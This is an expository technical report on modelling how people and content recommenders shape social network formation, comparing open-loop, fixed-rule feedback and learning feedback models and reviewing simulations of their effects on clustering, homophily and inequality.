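# Open-loop and closed-loop models of recommender systems in network formation

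## How networks form and where recommenders enter

A recommender system on a social platform selects what each user sees. A people recommender suggests users to connect with or follow, and a content recommender selects and orders posts. Both affect the platform's social network, the set of ties (friendships and follows) between its users, and both use it as one of their main inputs. Open-loop models treat the recommendations as an outside input, while closed-loop models let the changed network determine later recommendations.

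Suppose a user, Ana, accepts a suggestion to connect with Ben, forming a recommended tie. Ana now sees comments from Ben's friends, and within a month she adds one of them, Carla, whom no algorithm had suggested. The tie to Carla is organic, but it is also a mediated tie, since Ana would not have come across Carla without Ben. Some weeks later the platform refits its recommender to recent data, which includes both friendships. Ana now shares a contact with each of Carla's other friends, so they move up her list of suggestions. Such chains may be common, as *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites accounts that attribute more than half of all ties to algorithms.

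### Growth without a recommender

To work out how suggesting Ben to Ana changed her network, we need some idea of how it would have grown without the suggestion. A network formation model provides this. It is a rule, usually partly random, for how people arrive and ties appear. Researchers run the model many times and compare the results with real networks.

The best-known rule is preferential attachment. In the version of Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, one newcomer arrives at each step and forms $m$ ties, choosing existing user $i$ with probability

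$$\Pi(k_i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of ties $i$ already has, called the degree. Early arrivals pull ahead. A user who joined at step $t_i$ has about $m\sqrt{t/t_i}$ ties at time $t$, so someone who joined at step 100 ends up with ten times the ties of someone who joined at step 10,000. The share of users with $k$ ties falls off as $2m^2/k^3$, which is slow enough to leave a few enormous hubs. When Barabási and Albert let newcomers choose uniformly at random instead, the hubs disappeared.

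This rule has two weaknesses as a model of friendship. First, a newcomer would have to know how popular everybody is, whereas most social processes are local. *Friend of a friend models of network growth* (2021) stresses this objection. Second, in a large network grown this way, two friends of the same person hardly ever know each other, so the network has almost no triangles.

Jackson and Rogers (2004), in *Search in the Formation of Large Networks*, the working version of an article of 2007, dealt with both problems by splitting each arrival into two steps. The newcomer first meets $m_r$ strangers, picked uniformly at random, and forms a tie to each with probability $p_r$. It then looks through those strangers' contacts, meets $m_s$ of them, and forms a tie to each with probability $p_s$. Altogether it makes $m = p_r m_r + p_s m_s$ ties on average. If $d_i$ is the number of followers user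 $i$ has, then on average $d_i$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dd_i}{dt} = \frac{p_r m_r}{t} + \frac{p_s m_s\, d_i}{m\,t}.$$

The first term comes from strangers and is the same for every account. The second comes from search and is proportional to an account's current number of followers. Popular accounts gain more followers through search because more paths lead to them, even though nobody in the model looks for popular accounts.

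The balance between the two steps is the ratio $r = p_r m_r / p_s m_s$. If everyone starts with no followers, the share of users who end up with more than $d$ is

$$\left(\frac{rm}{d+rm}\right)^{1+r}.$$

If each newcomer forms ten ties, split evenly between strangers and friends of friends ($r=1$), this puts 1% of users above 90 followers. The share falls to 0.28% with four strangers for every friend of a friend ($r=4$).

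If meetings are split evenly and every meeting leads to a tie, a newcomer follows five strangers and one contact of each. These ten accounts follow ten others each, which makes a hundred two-step paths, and five of them close into triangles. At $r=4$, only two in a hundred close. Neither share shrinks as the network grows. More search therefore increases both clustering and inequality, and the simplest people recommenders repeat exactly this search step.

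Jackson and Rogers fitted $r$ to six real networks. They got 0.5 for links between web pages, 3.5 for economists who write papers together, 590 for friendships among 67 prison inmates and 1,000 for high-school romances. (According to Kellogg Insight's *Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends* (2008), the published article gives 0.57 for the web and 4.7 for co-authors.) They inferred $r$ from the spread of degrees, without any record of who introduced whom, so the high value for the prison does not show that inmates never meet through friends. The romance network is largely heterosexual, so it has almost no triangles however people meet. The growth equation is also approximate, because it replaces chance events with their averages. Jackson and Rogers checked it against simulations but did not prove it accurate. *Friend of a friend models of network growth* finds their analysis incomplete,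 and in places wrong, for the case where newcomers rarely form a tie to the stranger they met first.

### Triadic closure and homophily

The search step is one form of triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a shared contact to become connected. Networks also show homophily, which McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define as the principle that contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than between dissimilar people.

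Homophily has two sources that are hard to separate. People may prefer their own kind (choice homophily), or they may mostly have the chance to meet their own kind (induced homophily). Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, tried to separate the two using a year of email logs from 30,396 members of a large American university, matched to records of age, gender, department and courses. Very similar pairs formed new ties more often than average. But new ties also formed overwhelmingly between people who already shared a contact or an activity, and earlier choices and constraints had produced those shared circles. Kossinets and Watts concluded that a modest preference, compounded over many rounds, can produce striking segregation. On a platform, a recommender is another source of induced homophily, because it changes whom people have the chance to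 choose.

*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) shows this compounding in a model with two groups of users. At each step a randomly chosen user considers a candidate, who is a friend of a friend with probability $c$ and a random member of the population otherwise. The user accepts a candidate from the same group with probability $s$ and one from the other group with probability $1-s$. An accepted candidate replaces one of the user's old ties.

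Suppose the groups are of equal size and 70% of everyone's ties stay inside the group. A friend of a friend belongs to the user's own group if both steps stay inside or both cross over, which has probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, compared with 0.5 for a random candidate. With a mild preference for one's own group ($s = 0.6$), 60% of accepted random candidates come from that group, compared with 67% of accepted friends of friends, so closure amplifies the preference. Without any preference, the share among accepted friends of friends would be 58%, below the existing 70%, so closure alone lets segregation decay unless the groups have already separated completely.

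Asikainen and colleagues fitted this model to real networks, including Facebook friendships at 100 American universities. In the largest of those, and in a network of political blogs, the estimated preference was up to about 60% lower than a naive reading of the ties would suggest. This upper limit applies if every tie arises through closure. The estimate also assumes that the network has stabilized and that no other mechanism is at work, which is a strong assumption for any platform that suggests friends.

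### How a people recommender finds and ranks candidates

Platforms build on the same two regularities. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* that Meta, X and LinkedIn commonly name shared connections and common interests as key inputs in their public explanations. The simplest friend-of-friend rule counts the contacts two users have in common and suggests the pairs with the highest counts. A refinement called Adamic–Adar gives more weight to a shared contact who has few contacts, since a mutual friend with thirty friends is better evidence of acquaintance than one with thirty thousand.

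No large platform can score every pair of users. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the system at VK, a Russian social network whose friendship graph has 194 million active users and 28 billion ties. That many users make almost 19 quadrillion possible pairs. VK, like most large platforms, therefore works in two steps. Candidate generation picks a shortlist for each user with methods that need little compute, such as counters of user behaviour, Adamic–Adar and a learned search. Ranking then orders the shortlist with a model that needs more compute.

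Learned recommenders differ from fixed rules in their ranking model. Matrix factorisation, the older technique, gives each user a vector of numbers and scores a pair of users by the inner product of their vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until pairs with a good outcome score high. A graph neural network also scores pairs by inner product, but it computes each user's vector partly from the vectors of that user's contacts, which in turn depend on the vectors of their own contacts. VK's version goes two steps out and samples up to 30 contacts at each step. A new friendship can therefore change the vectors of many people besides the two new friends.

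Platforms differ in what they count as a good outcome. VK trains its model on 1.4 billion suggestions logged over three years. A suggestion is a positive example if the user added the friend, and a negative one if the user ignored or hid it. Utushkin and colleagues state that their model predicts whether users will accept suggestions, not which friendships would form without them. A pair that VK never suggested contributes no example, however likely the two people were to meet. VK periodically retrains the model from scratch on a fresh copy of the network, which by then includes ties that earlier suggestions produced.

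In a two-week experiment, the new model increased friend additions from recommendations by 16% compared with VK's previous ranker. That figure counts only ties made through the recommender, so it doesn't show how many of those pairs would have become friends anyway.

Snapchat made a similar change at the candidate stage. Its system used to walk the graph and collect friends of friends. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *GiGL* that it now also computes a graph-neural-network vector for each user daily and retrieves users with nearby vectors, and that this retrieval has become the largest source of candidates. Snapchat's engineers later replaced the friendship graph with one that keeps only pairs who interacted recently, and used friendships formed over the following days as positive examples. They also found that searching from the vectors of a user's friends instead of the user's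 own gave better results, so triadic closure remains part of the learned system.

Other systems are designed to increase clicks. *PAIR* (2026) describes a new candidate generator for a people recommender in LinkedIn's paid tier. The generator raised the click-through rate by 7.5% with the ranking step unchanged. Clicking on a profile doesn't by itself create a tie, so a model that predicts clicks well may not predict ties well.

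Content recommenders lead to ties less directly. A feed shows a user a stranger's post, and the user likes it and follows the author. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snapchat counts subscriptions among the measures it uses to judge changes to its video recommendations. Ties also affect how much people use the feed. In the VK experiment, time spent in the content feed rose by 0.28%, which Utushkin and colleagues attribute to users having more friends and therefore more to read.

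### Measures

Research on these loops relies heavily on four quantities.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (transitivity) | Share of two-step paths whose two ends also have a tie | Ben's four friends make six pairs; if three pairs know each other, clustering around Ben is 0.5 |
| Gini coefficient of followers | Inequality of follower counts, from 0 (all equal) to almost 1 (one user has them all) | Four users with 0, 0, 0 and 12 followers give 0.75 |
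| Same-group share of ties | Share of a group's ties that stay inside the group | Seven of ten ties inside the group give 0.7 |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one | An accepted suggestion that outscores three of four ignored ones gives 0.75 |

Clustering can be measured in two ways, and the results can differ greatly. The overall measure is the share of all two-step paths in the network whose endpoints are linked. The average measure calculates this share for the paths centred on each person, then averages across people. For film actors linked by appearing in the same film, Jackson and Rogers quote 0.20 for the overall measure and 0.79 for the average. The overall measure is lower because many of the paths are centred on hubs, whose contacts are seldom linked to each other.

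For the Gini coefficient, Zhang and colleagues order the $n$ users from fewest ties to most and compute

$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,d_i}{n\sum_i d_i} - \frac{n+1}{n},$$

where $d_i$ is here the count of the user in position $i$. The same formula works for followers. A same-group share means little until one knows the size of the group. If a group makes up 70% of all users, a share of 0.7 is what chance would give, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly subtract the group's share of the population.

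An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On VK's held-out data, ranking candidates by popularity scored 0.505, matrix factorisation 0.532, the previous production model 0.557 and the new graph neural network 0.628. These scores look low partly because every negative example is someone already selected as plausible at the candidate stage. The same model would probably score far higher against random strangers, so AUC figures from different datasets cannot be compared. Its AUC fell to 0.591 when Utushkin and colleagues let the training network include ties formed after the suggestion, among them the friendships the model was supposed to predict.

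## What open-loop and closed-loop models assume

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering. A heater on a timer is open loop because it runs from six to eight whatever the room's temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the heater according to the temperature, which the heater has changed. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, and an open loop as the same systems with the cycle broken. In a people recommender's cycle, the network affects the suggestions, which change the network.

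Engineers usually close a loop on purpose, to hold something steady, but platforms mostly closed theirs without planning to. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that designers of recommenders have not traditionally treated their task as controlling a system that changes over time. De Pasquale and her co-authors do treat it this way, and give users, the recommender and content creators an internal state each. A user's state, for example, follows $x^u_{t+1} = f^u(x^u_t, y^r_t)$, where $y^r_t$ is the content recommended at step $t$. Models of network formation have the same form, with the ties as the state.

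### The models as equations

Let $G(t)$ be the network at step $t$, meaning who is on the platform and who has a tie to whom, and let $R(t)$ be the recommendations that users see at that step. Every model discussed below then has the form

$$G(t+1) = F(G(t), R(t), \varepsilon(t)),$$

where $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise. The function $F$ contains everything users do, including whether they accept a suggestion and which organic ties they form. The models differ in where $R(t)$ comes from.

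In an open-loop model, $R(t)$ does not depend on how the network changes after the start. The modeller may fix it in advance, for instance as five random names per user per step, or may score all pairs once on the starting network $G(0)$ and recommend them in order of score for the rest of the run.

Under fixed-rule feedback, $R(t) = r(G(t))$. The model applies the same rule $r$ to the current network $G(t)$ at each step. Counting shared contacts is one such rule.

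Under learning feedback,

$$R(t) = r(G(t);\theta(t)), \qquad \theta(t) = \mathrm{Fit}(D(t)).$$

Here $\theta(t)$ stands for the recommender's parameters, such as the user vectors in matrix factorisation, and $D(t)$ is the log of past suggestions, responses and ties. Since the log depends on what the recommender showed earlier, past recommendations affect later ones through both the network and the parameters.

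Retraining alone does not create learning feedback. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) treats a model that retrains on data unaffected by its own decisions as an open-loop system with memory. If a platform took its training examples from a monthly survey of offline friendships, its suggestions would have little influence on the examples, however often engineers refitted the model. VK's log of its own suggestions, by contrast, depends directly on what the platform suggested. The paper distinguishes five feedback loops by the part of the decision system that a decision affects. Fixed-rule feedback is close to the "feature" loop, in which decisions change the inputs of an unchanged model, and learning feedback is close to the "ML model" loop, in which decisions change the training or validation data.

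"Fixed-rule feedback" and "learning feedback" are not standard terms. Authors call both "closed loop", and this report uses the three-way division only to keep them apart. De Pasquale and her co-authors use "closed loop" for both a toy platform that recommends content to each group with a fixed probability and systems that turn users' reactions into new training data. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) first describe two earlier models as leaving the loop unclosed, because users' preferences in them never change, and later describe the same two as modelling the closed loop.

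"Open loop" means only that the suggestions stay the same whatever Ana does. An open-loop model can still have knock-on effects, because $F$ depends on $G(t)$. For example, Ana's mediated tie to Carla can form even if every suggestion was fixed before step 1.

If the log $D(t)$ contains only the current ties and engineers refit the model from scratch, then $\theta(t)$ is a function of $G(t)$, and the learned recommender is formally a fixed rule, though a complicated one. When a user ignores a suggestion, the network doesn't change, so a fixed rule gives the pair the same score again, but a recommender that counts ignored suggestions as negative examples may lower the score of that pair and of others like it.

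### Five users, two rounds

An example network has five users, A to E. A is connected only to B. B is connected to everyone, and C and E are also connected to each other. In each round, the platform suggests one person to A, choosing whoever shares the most contacts with A and settling draws alphabetically. A accepts every suggestion, and no organic ties form.

At the start, C, D and E each share only one contact, B, with A. Both kinds of model suggest C first. An open-loop recommender has already made its list (C, D, E), so it suggests D next. A fixed friend-of-friend rule recounts shared contacts after A connects to C. D still shares only B with A, but E now shares both B and C, so the rule suggests E.

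| | Round 1 | Shared contacts with A before round 2 | Round 2 | Clustering after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | C | Not recounted | D | 0.64 |
| Fixed-rule feedback | C | D has 1, E has 2 | E | 0.80 |

Overall clustering starts at 3 closed paths out of 8. It ends at 9 out of 14 in the open-loop run and 12 out of 15 in the feedback run. D gains a second contact in the open-loop run but gains no contacts in the feedback run. The whole difference comes from one accepted suggestion, which raised E's score without changing anything about E.

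In each run, a third round would connect A to the one remaining user, making the two networks identical again. On a real platform, candidates do not run out after three rounds, and each tie also changes the scores of other people's candidates.

### Published models

The simplest published studies are single-round audits, in which the researcher runs a recommender once on a given network and counts who appears in the suggestions. Fabbri and his co-authors published such an audit in 2020 and acknowledged that one round cannot show how accepted suggestions change the next ones.

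Their follow-up, *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021), uses a closed-loop model that trains the recommender on the current network at the start of each round. The simulation then samples 20% of users, shows each one three friends of friends, adds the accepted ties and passes the enlarged network to the next round. It runs for 20 rounds and never repeats a refused suggestion. One of the four recommenders is a collaborative filter, a form of matrix factorisation fitted to the existing ties. Even the random baseline is closed-loop, because it draws from friends of friends, a pool that changes as the network does.

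Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, ran a fixed rule for 2,500 steps on a network of 1,000 users. The probability $p$ that user $s$ connects with a suggested user $d$ follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{size}(s) + \beta_2\,\mathrm{common}(s,d) + \beta_3\,\mathrm{similarity}(s,d) + \text{noise},$$

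where size is the number of contacts $s$ has and common is the number of contacts the two share. Both change with the network, while similarity and the four weights stay constant. There is a second route for feedback in how often people receive suggestions. A user with 50 contacts waits 500 steps on average for the next list, and a user with 100 contacts waits 333. The simulator uses this one formula both to rank candidates and, with fresh noise, to determine who connects. The recommender therefore already has the right model of its users, apart from the noise, and has next to nothing to learn.

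In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara and colleagues (2022) repeatedly applied five recommenders to simulated follower networks until each user had received 30 suggestions. In all these repeated-round simulations, the network grows only through the recommender.

Zhang and colleagues included organic growth. They added a third phase to the Jackson–Rogers model, in which both existing users and newcomers receive suggestions, and tested two recommenders. The first is closed-loop and suggests friends of friends in the current network. The second, called Latent, scores each pair by the inner product of two vectors that stay constant throughout the run. It is open-loop by the definition above because ties never change its scores, although new arrivals do enter its pool of candidates.

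*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) presents the model with the most components. The model recommends posts, and users may follow people whose posts they come across. Every five steps, a graph attention network (a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) retrains on the result.

| Model | Do recommendations respond to the network? | Does the recommender learn? | Do organic ties form alongside? | Kind |
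|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-round audits | No, one scoring of the starting network | At most once | No | Open loop |
| Zhang and colleagues, Latent rule | No | No | Yes | Open loop |
| Zhang and colleagues, friend-of-friend rule | Yes | No | Yes | Fixed-rule feedback |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Fixed-rule feedback |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Yes | In part (one method, node2vec, fits vectors to the network) | No | Mostly fixed-rule feedback |
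| Fabbri and colleagues, shared-contact, random-walk and random rules | Yes | No | No | Fixed-rule feedback |
| Fabbri and colleagues, collaborative filter | Yes | Yes, every round | No | Learning feedback |
| Koley and Digrajkar | Yes | Yes, every five steps | Yes | Learning feedback |

Koley and Digrajkar justify their simulator by claiming that existing ones either hold the network fixed or treat recommendations as an outside input, but the table includes earlier simulators that do neither. Four years before, Fabbri and colleagues refitted a collaborative filter to a network that its own suggestions had enlarged, although their filter is a borderline case, as described above, because it learns from ties but not from refusals. Akpinar and colleagues recomputed every score from current ties. Koley and Digrajkar support their claim with two general works on agent-based modelling, from 2002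 and 2005, and their comparison of five earlier approaches omits people-recommender simulations.

It is still true, more narrowly, that no other model in the table has both a recommender that learns and organic ties that form alongside it. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier simulations on different grounds, for treating recommended ties as the only change in the network. This criticism is right about the repeated-round models above, but it fits less well with the 2018 work of Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau. According to Fabbri and colleagues, that work combined organic growth with a random-walk recommender, though under strong assumptions.

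### Closed loops in which ties never change

Many papers with "closed loop" in the title are about opinions. In these papers, the recommender responds to what users think or click, but users' contacts stay fixed.

The smallest case has one reader. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, give the reader an opinion $o(t)$ between −1 and 1 and a recommender that shows articles with position $p(t)$, either −1 or 1. The opinion follows

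$$o(t+1) = \alpha\, o(0) + \beta\, o(t) + \gamma\, p(t),$$

with weights that sum to one. The reader clicks with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, o(t)\,p(t)$, so agreement makes a click more likely. The recommender keeps a running click rate for each position. It shows the more successful one with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the other with probability $\epsilon$.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.7$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a reader who starts at 0.3 ends up near 0.5 if the recommender settles on +1 articles and near −0.1 if it settles on −1 articles. Which happens depends on early clicks. With an open-loop recommender that ignores clicks and shows the two positions at random, the average is 0.2. An open-loop model could reproduce either of the other outcomes only if the modeller already knew which articles the reader would get.

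Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, put many users on a fixed network. Their opinions follow

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + \Lambda\, x(0),$$

where $A$ holds the influence of contacts, $B$ the influence of the recommender, $\Lambda$ each user's attachment to their first opinion and $u(t)$ the single position that the recommender shows to everybody. In the simplest version $u(t)$ is the current average opinion, which makes it fixed-rule feedback on opinions. Sprenger and colleagues prove that opinions then evolve as if each user whom the recommender influences had a faint extra tie to everyone on the platform. These extra ties have constant weight, and the real network in $A$ stays as it was.

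Davidson and Ye's model has no ties between users. Its recommender learns from likes, dislikes and watching time, and users affect one another only because it also promotes posts that are popular with others. Such a model may show opinions diverging, but it cannot show whether people stop following those they disagree with. That requires a model in which both ties and opinions can change. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) simulates this by combining a people recommender with a model of opinion change.

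Research on online shopping also models learning feedback without social ties. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), for example, periodically retrains recommenders on the purchases they influenced.

### What each kind can answer, and when an open loop is enough

An open-loop model can show whom a recommender favours today and how a given batch of recommended ties affects later organic growth. Because the suggestions are identical in every run, any difference between runs must come from the users or from chance. It cannot show a skew in the suggestions that grows because of the ties earlier suggestions created. In an example from Akpinar and colleagues, a fairness constraint that made two groups appear at equal rates in every list would have passed a single-round audit, yet the gap in the groups' average number of contacts kept growing.

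A model with fixed-rule feedback can show whether a known algorithm amplifies an existing difference. It cannot represent a recommender whose predictions about a group are inaccurate because it seldom suggests the group's members and so collects little data about them. Representing such a recommender requires learning feedback, and the result then depends on many more choices, such as what the platform logs, how often it refits the recommender and whether an ignored suggestion counts as a refusal.

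An open-loop model's error depends on how much the network changes while the recommendations stay fixed. The settings used by Fabbri and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Their original network has 500,000 users and 2.8 million ties. Each round reaches 100,000 users, who accept about one suggestion each, so the number of ties grows by about 3.6% in the first round. Suggestions scored on the original network would still be mostly right in the second round. After 20 rounds, the network would have gained about two million ties, or 71%, and the original scores would be badly out of date.

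A short horizon therefore justifies using an open-loop model, but only to draw conclusions about that horizon. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, for example, friend-of-friend suggestions made the number of contacts per user more equal at first and less equal later.

Low acceptance has a similar effect. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), another simulation of users choosing items, includes an adoption rate, the probability that an active user chooses from the recommender's list rather than independently. When this rate is zero, there is no loop, however often the recommender retrains. On a social network, organic ties would still change the scores, but the modeller could simulate the network without a recommender, compute the suggestions along the way and feed them in as an outside input. The error from doing this comes only from accepted suggestions and the mediated ties that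 follow from them. Even if average acceptance is low, when most acceptances go to a few popular accounts, scores around those accounts can change quickly while scores in the rest of the network hardly change.

Slow retraining does not by itself justify an open-loop model, because the recommendations can change even while the parameters $\theta$ stay constant. The simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* runs in daily steps and refits at the end of each month, so it has no learning feedback within a month. A people recommender on the same schedule would still have fixed-rule feedback within the month if it took its inputs from the current network. Snapchat's daily user vectors, for instance, can change with the network without retraining. An open-loop model would be accurate for a slowly retrained recommender only if the recommender also computed its suggestions from an old copy of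 the network.

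## How recommended ties change the ties people form on their own

A recommendation can keep changing a network long after a user accepts it, even if the recommender never learns anything. The new tie gives both people new friends of friends, some of whom later become friends without being recommended. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, gives the example of a researcher who usually cites papers from a familiar circle. One algorithmic suggestion from outside that circle connects the researcher to unfamiliar authors, which affects the papers the researcher later finds on their own.

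Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network of five users, A to E, in which a recommender has just connected A and B. A newcomer, F, meets B by chance, forms a tie, and looks through B's other contacts, A, C, D and E. F can reach C, D and E through organic ties, but A only through the recommended one. If F adds A, F–A is a mediated tie. It could form even if the platform had switched off its recommender before F arrived, because no algorithm suggested A to F.

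*Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025) reports an experiment in which a shared contact made social media users 35% more likely to follow an account back. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand had their own account follow the users, and randomised whether each user already had a tie to one of that account's followers. They attribute the effect to a minimal cue that a mutual follower might exist. A recommended tie may therefore both bring A within F's reach and make F more willing to connect. The model of Zhang and colleagues includes only the first effect.

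In an offline experiment reported in *Engineering Social Networks*, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark to classrooms of about 30 and social groups of about seven. They inferred ties from calls, texts and Bluetooth records of who met whom. Sharing a social group made two students 32 percentage points more likely to form a tie, from a baseline of 9%. When they separated ties formed pair by pair from ties formed through triangles, almost all of the effect came through triangles. The estimate for pairs is imprecise, and members of a small group meet all at once, unlike two users introduced by a platform. Still, counting only the pairs that an intervention put together can give a poor picture of the network it produced.

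### The model step by step

The simulation by Zhang and colleagues adds a recommendation phase to the Jackson–Rogers model. Each newcomer first meets 100 randomly chosen existing users, and the probability of forming a tie with each depends on the inner product of the two users' trait vectors. The newcomer then considers 100 friends of friends and adds each with probability 0.05, which gives about five more ties. In the recommendation phase, both newcomers and existing users accept a suggestion with probability 0.5, regardless of who is suggested.

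The starting network has two groups of 50 users. Users' vectors are close to (0, 1) in one group and (1, 0) in the other, so the inner product is about 1 within a group and about 0 across groups. Newcomers therefore tend to choose strangers from their own group. Five newcomers arrive at each step. The recommender switches on at step 50 and off at step 100, 200 or 400, depending on the run. If nobody leaves, the network has 350 users at step 50, 600 at step 100 and 2,100 at step 400. Zhang and colleagues ran each version with five random seeds and averaged the results.

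They compared two recommenders. The friend-of-friend recommender picks uniformly at random from the users two steps away. The similarity recommender, called Latent, picks candidate $j$ for user $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{10\, s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the inner product of the two users' vectors. The inner product grows with the vectors' length as well as their similarity, so Latent also favours users with broad appeal. For a user at (0, 1), a candidate at (0, 1.3) is about 20 times as likely to be recommended as one at (0, 1), although both vectors point in the same direction.

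Although the similarity recommender is open-loop, it still produces mediated ties, because newcomers explore a network that its suggestions have changed.

### Separating the effects

On a live platform nobody can observe the same network with and without a recommender. In a simulation one can, and Zhang and colleagues define each effect as a difference between runs. Let $m_T$ be some measure of the network at step $T$, such as clustering. It takes the value $m_T^{\text{none}}$ in a run without recommendations and $m_T^{\text{rec}}$ in a run with them. In another run, which gives $m_T^{\text{unmed}}$, the recommender works as usual but newcomers may search for friends of friends only along organic ties, so no mediated ties form. Then

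$$\text{total}_T = m_T^{\text{rec}} - m_T^{\text{none}},$$
$$\text{direct}_T = m_T^{\text{unmed}} - m_T^{\text{none}},$$
$$\text{indirect}_T = m_T^{\text{rec}} - m_T^{\text{unmed}}.$$

If the recommender stops at step $\bar t$, the delayed effect at a later step is the change in the total effect since then:

$$\text{delayed}_T = \text{total}_T - \text{total}_{\bar t}.$$

Suppose a group's same-group share exceeds its share of the population by 0.10 throughout the run without recommendations. In the full run, the excess is 0.30 when the recommender stops and 0.20 at the end. In the run without mediated ties, it is 0.14 at the end. The total effect at the end is therefore 0.10 (0.20 − 0.10), of which 0.04 (0.14 − 0.10) is direct and the remaining 0.06 is indirect. The total effect was 0.20 when the recommender stopped, so the delayed effect is −0.10 (0.10 − 0.20).

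Deleting mediated ties from the finished network would be simpler than the extra run, but it would leave the network with fewer ties, which alone would change most measures. It would also miss ties that depend on a recommendation less directly. Suppose a later newcomer meets F and adds A through the tie F–A. Both steps of that path are organic, but the new tie still depends on the suggestion that connected A and B. In the run without mediated ties, neither F–A nor any tie that depends on it forms.

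The extra run restricts only the newcomers' own search, so the friend-of-friend recommender can still base new suggestions on ties it caused earlier. Ties formed from those suggestions also count as direct effects. The indirect effect therefore measures only feedback through organic growth, not the network's effect on later recommendations.

### What the simulations found

| Measure | Similarity recommender | Friend-of-friend recommender | After recommendations stop |
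|---|---|---|---|
| Same-group ties | More | Fewer | Both return towards the run without recommendations |
| Clustering | Higher | Lower | Both return towards the run without recommendations |
| Inequality in number of contacts (Gini) | Higher | Lower at first, higher later | Jumps for both, most for friend-of-friend |
| Mediated share of newcomers' ties to friends of friends | Grows with time switched on | Grows with time switched on | Stays level |

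Friend-of-friend suggestions can lower clustering even though each accepted one closes a triangle, because both users also gain a new contact, who forms a pair with every contact they already had. Suppose a user has ten contacts, who make 45 pairs, and nine of those pairs know each other, so clustering around the user is 0.20. If an eleventh contact knows just one of the ten, 10 of 55 pairs know each other and clustering falls to 0.18. If the eleventh knows five of the ten, 14 of 55 pairs do and clustering rises to 0.25.

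The recommender in this model chooses uniformly at random among candidates, so it doesn't favor those with many shared contacts. When Zhang and colleagues instead used Adamic–Adar scores, which do favor them, clustering rose dramatically. Platforms commonly rank by shared connections, so the Adamic–Adar result probably better reflects how their friend suggestions affect clustering.

The similarity recommender's effect on clustering also depends on the population. When vectors vary widely within each group, the recommender concentrates its suggestions on a few users with long vectors. Two people who already know each other are then likely to receive the same suggestion, and a triangle closes if both accept. When the vectors are nearly identical, shared suggestions are rarer, and the recommender lowered clustering.

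The effect also depends on group sizes and preferences. In another version, 60% of users belonged to a majority whose members connected slightly more readily with the minority than with each other, while minority users strongly preferred their own group. Friend-of-friend suggestions then raised same-group ties in the majority and lowered them in the minority. Most of a majority user's contacts were in the minority. The minority users those contacts knew were often already connected to the user, so the remaining candidates were more often from the majority.

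Mediated ties were biased in the same direction as the recommender behind them. About a third of newcomers' unmediated ties to friends of friends crossed groups, whichever recommender was running. The proportion was lower for mediated ties under the similarity recommender and higher under the friend-of-friend one. In the runs without mediated ties, the measures returned to their natural course faster after the recommender stopped. The indirect effect also became a larger share of the total effect over time. A study that counted only recommended ties would therefore understate the recommender's influence, and the relative error would grow after the recommender stopped.

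### Why inequality jumps after the recommender stops

Friend-of-friend suggestions at first make the number of contacts more equal across users, because they favour popular users less than the similarity recommender does. Relative differences also shrink when users gain the same number of contacts. For example, if one user has 5 contacts and another has 15, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.125 when each gains 10.

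When the recommender stops, inequality rises sharply. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the arrival of new users. Everyone who was present while the recommender was on has many extra contacts, while later arrivals have only the contacts they find themselves. As more arrive, the well-connected users become a shrinking minority of the network.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the recommender stops at step 100, when all 600 users have 30 contacts, and everyone who arrives later has 10. The Gini coefficient rises from zero at step 100 to 0.25 at step 220, when later arrivals make up half the network, and is 0.26 at step 400. It rises even though nobody has lost a contact and the recommender favoured nobody within the earlier cohort. The coefficient would then fall as the earlier cohort's share of the network shrank, reaching 0.15 by about step 1,180. The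 calculation ignores the contacts that earlier users keep gaining, but it suggests that part of the "long-term" increase might fade in a longer run.

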